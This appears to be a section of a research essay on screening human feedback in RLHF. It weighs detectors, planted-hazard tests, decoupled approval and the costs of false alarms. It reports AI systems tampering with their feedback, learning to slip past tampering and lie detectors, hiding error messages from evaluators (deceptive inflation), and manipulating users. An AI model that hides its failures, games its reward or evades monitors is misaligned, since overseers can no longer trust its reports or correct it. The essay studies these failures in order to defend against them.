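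Uesato and colleagues tested a method for reducing tampering with feedback in a simulated 3D world where a system collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the system's feedback, so it could change the feedback by moving the blocks. One version of the method reduced tampering to the level of a system that received its true score directly and had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

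| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True score, which tampering can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

To use this in RLHF, a developer could have evaluators chat with the policy or read one of its answers, then rate another answer that the policy wrote independently. If the chat made an evaluator more lenient, training would not reinforce what the policy did in the chat. The method would also help if, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, strain from earlier outputs changes how people rate later ones.

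But most judgment hazards raise their own ratings. The misleading argument about warfarin persuades the evaluator that the answer containing it is correct, so if she has to rate that answer, it doesn't matter what she read before. The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every action she might rate, and the researchers acknowledge that it often won't be. They suspect the method might still work if the policy rarely chooses outputs that inflate their own ratings, but they leave this to future research. So decoupled approval can supplement a screen but can't replace it.

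### Keeping a detector out of training

The simplest way to stop training from finding the gaps in a detector is to keep the detector's verdicts from affecting training. The screen's verdicts always affect it, because even a screen that gives no scores determines which answers get rated. The calculation for dropped answers shows that this is enough to make training favour the hazards the screen misses. The developer can, however, keep a second detector that neither blocks answers nor contributes to scores.

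The second detector would check samples of the policy's answers during training and before release. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of separate monitoring, and Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system. The second detector works best if its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. But in one of the lie-detector experiments, even the original detector remained useful. A policy that lied in 93% of its answers had learned to stay just below the detector's cut-off, but many of its lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

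Training can still act on the second detector through the developer's decisions. If the detector raises an alarm and the developer just retrains until the alarm stops, the developer is selecting for models that the detector misses. If each retrained model still has the fault but has a 10% chance of passing the check, there is a 65% chance that at least one in ten attempts will pass. The developer should use an alarm to find out what went wrong, for example by looking for the gap in the screen, and then check the repaired model with a fresh detector.

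Hubinger considered a similar arrangement, in which oversight would not be part of the training objective and an overseer would fix or reject unacceptable models. He doubted it would be competitive. Training is an efficient way to improve a model, and a developer who keeps a detector out of training gives up some of that improvement.

### Testing the screen with planted hazards

To measure a screen's detection rate, a developer can plant known hazards among ordinary outputs and count how many get through. If the screen catches all 300 planted hazards, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate for hazards like those is below about 1%, because a screen that missed 1% would catch all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted hazards with no misses.

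A detector can be accurate on the tampering it was tested on and still miss the kinds that emerge when a system is trained against it. Before using their tampering detector in training, Uesato and colleagues tried it on a separate system that had learned to tamper, and it missed none of the episodes with tampering. When they then trained a new system with a penalty from the detector, that system learned to move both blocks a little at a time instead of pushing one straight to the desired position. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried had a similar weakness.

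A developer should therefore spread the tests over many kinds of hazard. In the invented example where stopped answers score 0, the screen has to stop more than 31.4% of every kind. If it catches three out of three hazards of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so for that kind, because a screen that stopped only 31.4% would catch all three just 3.1% of the time (0.314^3). With the effort needed to plant 300 appeals for sympathy, the developer could test 100 kinds of hazard. This is only a rough guide, because a kind may include wordings that the screen always misses, and the lie-detector results suggest that a model will learn to use them in training. Davidson's persuader models could supply kinds that nobody had thought of.

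Planted hazards also go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer needs to examine the policy's own outputs. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of flattery and offensive language on their manipulative models, and many scored about the same as before training. The model that exploited 2% of users showed no difference. Extra safety training improved the scores of models that were still giving harmful encouragement. The researchers concluded that a developer would have to inspect answers to the kinds of request used in training, since other requests might not trigger the behaviour.

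At each stage of training, reviewers with plenty of time could check 300 randomly chosen answers that had passed the screen. If the policy misled 2% of users, the sample would almost certainly include at least one case, though the reviewers would still have to recognise it. If it misled 0.1%, the chance of including one would be only 26%. The developer could improve the odds by sampling more of the answers that training has made much more common. This review would still miss the bias in *Alignment Tampering*, because each answer there deserves its rating.

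## What screening costs in feedback quality

A screen can catch most hazards and still make the ratings worse, because evaluators know less about the answers they rate and some good answers never get a rating. Screening also takes money and time, and it can change how much evaluators trust what they see.

### Rating what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model when evaluators see only part of what it does. In the main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computation. It can try this normally or add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, which is all the evaluator sees. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and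 hid the error.

The researchers assume that she rates a log by averaging over everything that might have produced it:

apparent value = Σ (her probability for each possible course of events) × (its true value).

Suppose she thinks the two explanations for a log that mentions only the drivers are equally likely.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
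| CUDA installed | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| Assistant stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying it with normal logging both is and appears to be worth 3.5 on average. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 3.0 but appears to be worth 4.5, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, and it requires no intent to deceive.

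A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, with a value of 1, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has a value of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so training favours it. The assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. The researchers call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next step.

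At least one of these failures provably occurs whenever the best-looking policy differs from the truly best one, provided that the same events always produce the same log. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. The average overestimate must therefore rise, the average underestimate must fall, or both.

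Screens are designed to create this kind of partial view. If the summary of the warfarin answer is only "Cites a trial", the evaluator can't tell whether the trial is real. The policy then earns more reward by inventing trials if she trusts such summaries, and if she distrusts them, it may earn more by padding every answer with evidence that will appear in the summary.

The theorem doesn't show that a screened view is worse than the original, though. In this model, an evaluator who sees everything judges correctly, whereas screens are used because the full answer can mislead her. Screening removes misleading material but causes other errors by hiding information she needs, and only measurement can show which errors are larger.

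### Working backwards from what the evaluator believed

If the developer knew what an evaluator believed when she saw each log, it could use her ratings to work out how she values the events themselves. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong policy in all four. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those results to luck.

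The method can fail because different values can produce identical ratings. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned error messages off. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her ratings depend only on the average of their values, which is 11. Values of 0 with error messages on and 22 with them off would also fit her ratings, and a policy trained on those values would turn error messages off. More ratings of the same logs wouldn't help. When only one set of values fits the ratings, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

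*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to relax the requirement to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. The developer would instead need a model flexible enough to include the evaluator's actual beliefs among the possibilities. But the practical version of this proposal is preliminary and untested, and it requires evaluators to recognise every bad feature at least some of the time. A screen that removed every invented trial would prevent this, because the ratings would contain no evidence of how much evaluators object to them.

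### False alarms outnumber the hazards

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers, of which 50 are judgment hazards. The screen catches 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless answers | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |

Only 18% of the stopped answers are hazards, because harmless answers far outnumber hazards before screening. Losing 199 ratings out of nearly 10,000 would hardly matter if the losses were random. But suppose 300 of the harmless answers discuss contested moral questions, and 120 of the 199 wrongly stopped answers are among them. The developer then loses 40% of its ratings on those questions and only 0.8% of the rest.

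Nobody appears to have measured which answers screens flag by mistake, but we have reasons to expect this kind of pattern. A screen designed to detect persuasive answers will also react to good new arguments, such as the one about boiling lobsters, and a screen trained on past ratings will have few examples from unfamiliar subjects.

Disagreement between evaluators can also look like distortion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two datasets and attributed most of it to individual taste, not error. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the causes. They compared the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset, with the rankings from eight reward models, and had three people relabel a sample and explain their reasons.

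Some of the original choices contradicted all eight models. In the sampled cases where the new labellers also rejected the original choice, 64% of the problems were plain mistakes. When the new labellers disagreed among themselves, mistakes accounted for only 2%. The other causes were mostly subjective questions, different ideas of what makes an answer good, and different thresholds for calling it good enough.

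A filter based on agreement with the models would also remove a larger share of ratings about harmlessness than about helpfulness. Three or fewer of the eight models agreed with the human choice in 39% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 21% of helpfulness comparisons. This is indirect evidence about contested values, because in many harmlessness comparisons evaluators had to choose between two bad answers.

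Developers can lose dissenting views without dropping any answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that simultaneously estimates each rater's reliability and the "true" preference in each comparison. This makes sense if some raters are careless or know less about the subject. On a moral question, however, a careful rater with an unusual view may look unreliable because she often disagrees with the others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how developers combine reasonable but conflicting ratings determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system.

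How serious these losses are depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. If raters apply the developer's own views to new cases, the developer can overrule them freely, so the only loss from a missing rating is the work of replacing it. If their ratings are evidence of what a community believes, losing them unevenly biases the evidence. If raters have some authority of their own over how the system should behave, a screen that removes moral arguments also takes decisions away from them.

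### What happened when researchers removed suspect ratings

Removing ratings can improve training, although the experiments so far have cleaned data after people rated it. Yeh and colleagues reversed the human choice when all eight reward models disagreed with it. They also removed harmlessness comparisons in which only one to three models agreed with the human choice, which made up about 31% of the harmlessness data. They deliberately kept most of the comparisons that seemed to reflect differences of taste. GPT-4o judged that a small language model trained on the cleaned data tied with or beat one trained on the original data for 77% of 100 test requests. With three other training methods, the figure was 71% to 73%. These figures include ties, so they look stronger than win rates alone would.

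A broader test gave less consistent results. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four datasets. They trained a model on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the scores for three rules that removed comparisons, where higher is better.

| When to remove a comparison | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
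|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| More than half of six reward models disagree with the recorded choice | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| All six reward models disagree with it | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with it | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

The majority rule raised the score on all four datasets. The unanimous rule lowered it on three, even though it removes only comparisons that the majority rule would also remove. This result is hard to explain and is a reason not to rely too much on any one score. With four other language models, the majority rule raised the score in 11 of 16 tests and lowered it in the other five.

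Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority rule would remove. Many of the requests were greetings, vague questions, or instructions to describe products without any information about them. Removing such comparisons loses little useful feedback, so the good results don't show that a developer could safely remove a new moral argument. The scores might not reflect that loss either, because the judges were AI models, which may also undervalue unusual views. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, since nobody knows which of the original ratings were correct.

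### What screening costs in money, time and trust

Collecting human ratings is already one of the main expenses of RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF. Suppose that rating an answer costs $1 and screening it with a model costs 2 cents. Screening the 10,000 answers in the earlier example then costs $200. If a specialist paid $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of the 244 stopped answers, the checks take 61 hours and cost $2,440. The total of $2,640 adds about a quarter to the cost of the ratings and works out to about $59 for each hazard the screen catches. Most of this money is spent on checking false alarms.

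Two specialists would need nearly four working days for those reviews. Pausing training until they finish would lengthen every round, but if training continues, their verdicts will be about an earlier version of the policy.

Evaluators who know about the screen may also behave differently. Some may assume that anything they see is safe and check it less carefully, while others may resent the filtering or suspect that it hides something important. Even a small effect would matter, because evaluators mostly rate harmless answers. If their accuracy on those answers fell by one percentage point, they would get about 100 more ratings wrong in 10,000, which would outweigh the benefit of correcting their ratings of all 50 hazards.

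### When a screened view pays for itself

Giving evaluators a screened view of every answer, such as a summary, makes them better at rating hazards but worse at rating everything else.

| | Original answer | Screened view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings of harmless answers | 85% | 78% |
| Correct ratings of hazards | 5% | 60% |

The screened view loses 7 points on each harmless answer and gains 55 on each hazard. If a share h of the answers are hazards, it improves average accuracy when

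0.55 × h > 0.07 × (1 − h),

which is true when h is above 7/62, or about 11%. With 50 hazards in 10,000 answers, h is only 0.5%. Evaluators would be right 84.6% of the time with the original answers and 77.9% with the screened view.

If evaluators saw the screened view only for answers that the screen flags, they would see it for 45 hazards and 199 harmless answers, gaining about 25 correct ratings and losing about 14. The break-even point would fall from 11% to about 0.3%. However, unlike summarising every answer, this approach relies on the screen to recognise hazards.

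Few developers could fill in these tables with real figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report how often raters agreed. Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, which requires careful second ratings of a sample. To find the break-even point, a developer would need those second ratings for both views, and for hazards and harmless answers separately.

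### Why average accuracy can mislead

The calculation treats the share of hazards as fixed, but training changes it. Suppose every harmless answer deserves approval and every hazard deserves rejection. Evaluators who see the original answers approve 85% of the harmless ones but 95% of the hazards. If the developer uses approval rates as scores, each round of training at β = 10 multiplies the odds of a hazard by e^(10 × 0.10), or about 2.7. Evaluators with the screened view approve 78% of harmless answers and 40% of hazards, so training makes hazards rarer.

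| | Hazards, training on original answers | Accuracy with original answers | Accuracy with screened views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5% | 84.6% | 77.9% |
| After 1 round | 1.3% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| After 3 rounds | 9.2% | 77.7% | 78.0% |
| After 5 rounds | 42.7% | 50.8% | 78.0% |

A developer who compared the two views before training would choose the original answers, and that choice would seem right for the first two rounds. By the fifth round, nearly half of the policy's answers would be hazards. Hazards were too rare at the start to affect average accuracy much, but they received more reward than honest answers, which matters more as training continues.

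Even without a screen, training can discourage hazards that evaluators usually misjudge. If evaluators approved only 80% of the hazards they saw in the original, they would be wrong about most of them, but the hazards would still score lower on average than harmless answers. For each kind of hazard, a developer should therefore check the accuracy of the ratings and compare the average score with that of harmless answers, because training will favour any kind that the screened view does not reveal.

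If the errors behind the 7-point loss on harmless answers are random, they mainly slow training down. But if the summaries always leave out tone, evaluators can't reward kindness, and the policy may stop producing kind answers. That wouldn't lower the measured accuracy any further, because the evaluators would never see the change.

### Screening only where mistakes are expensive

Screening only certain subjects, such as medicine, could reduce these losses. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are medical and contain 30 of the 50 hazards. If evaluators saw the screened view for those answers alone, they would rate about 17 more hazards correctly and 68 fewer harmless answers correctly. That is still a net loss if all mistakes count equally, but it would be worthwhile if wrongly rating a hazard did more than about four times as much damage as wrongly rating a harmless answer. Using the screened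 view for all 10,000 answers would be worthwhile only if wrongly rating a hazard did more than about 25 times as much damage.

The 20 hazards on other subjects would all still reach evaluators, and training could make them more common. A policy that learned to flatter people about their holiday plans might also flatter patients. Some high-stakes subjects, such as politics, are also where people disagree most about values, so this approach may concentrate false alarms where they do the most damage.

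### Rating some of the originals anyway

A random sample of unscreened answers can show what the screen removes. Lang and colleagues mention a similar idea, which is to combine a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. The sample should include answers that the screen would stop, and the people rating them should have plenty of time and know that some answers may be manipulative.

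If the developer sends one stopped answer in ten to these reviewers, it can count each of their ratings ten times to make up for the missing ones. This corrects the uneven loss on average, but the resulting estimates can be imprecise. Of the 120 stopped answers on contested moral questions, about 12 would get a rating. If reviewers approved half of those 12, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Sampling half of the 120 instead would narrow the range to roughly 37% to 63%. The developer could therefore take a larger sample from subjects where it expects more false alarms.

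Sampling a tenth of the 244 stopped answers would expose evaluators to only four or five hazards. Belief modelling requires evaluators to recognise bad features, and sampling would give them a chance to recognise those that the screen normally removes.

When raters disagree, the developer can keep their separate ratings instead of averaging them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each rater's choices so that reward models can learn where people differ. Yeh and colleagues suggest giving difficult comparisons to more raters and adding a "both are bad" option. Both changes would help a developer tell real disagreements from forced choices.

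### Telling evaluators what the screen removed

In the CUDA example, hiding errors worked because two different events produced the same log. A line reading "error message removed" would have let the evaluator tell them apart. Similarly, if a screen cuts the invented warfarin trial, a note that the trial doesn't exist lets the evaluator penalise the policy for inventing it.

Notes can also change ratings in unintended ways. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which human raters' beliefs about an AI system's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. A vague warning that the screen removed something suspicious might make evaluators distrust the whole answer. The policy could then learn to over-explain itself, as the overjustifying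 assistant does.

Notes should do less harm if they are specific about what kind of material the screen removed, whether it checked the claim, and how often it is wrong. With the numbers used here, about four in five flagged answers are harmless, and an evaluator who doesn't know that will probably take a flag as evidence that the answer is bad. The developer can test the wording by showing some evaluators the cut answer with the note and others the same cut answer without it, then comparing both groups' ratings with careful ratings of the original answers.
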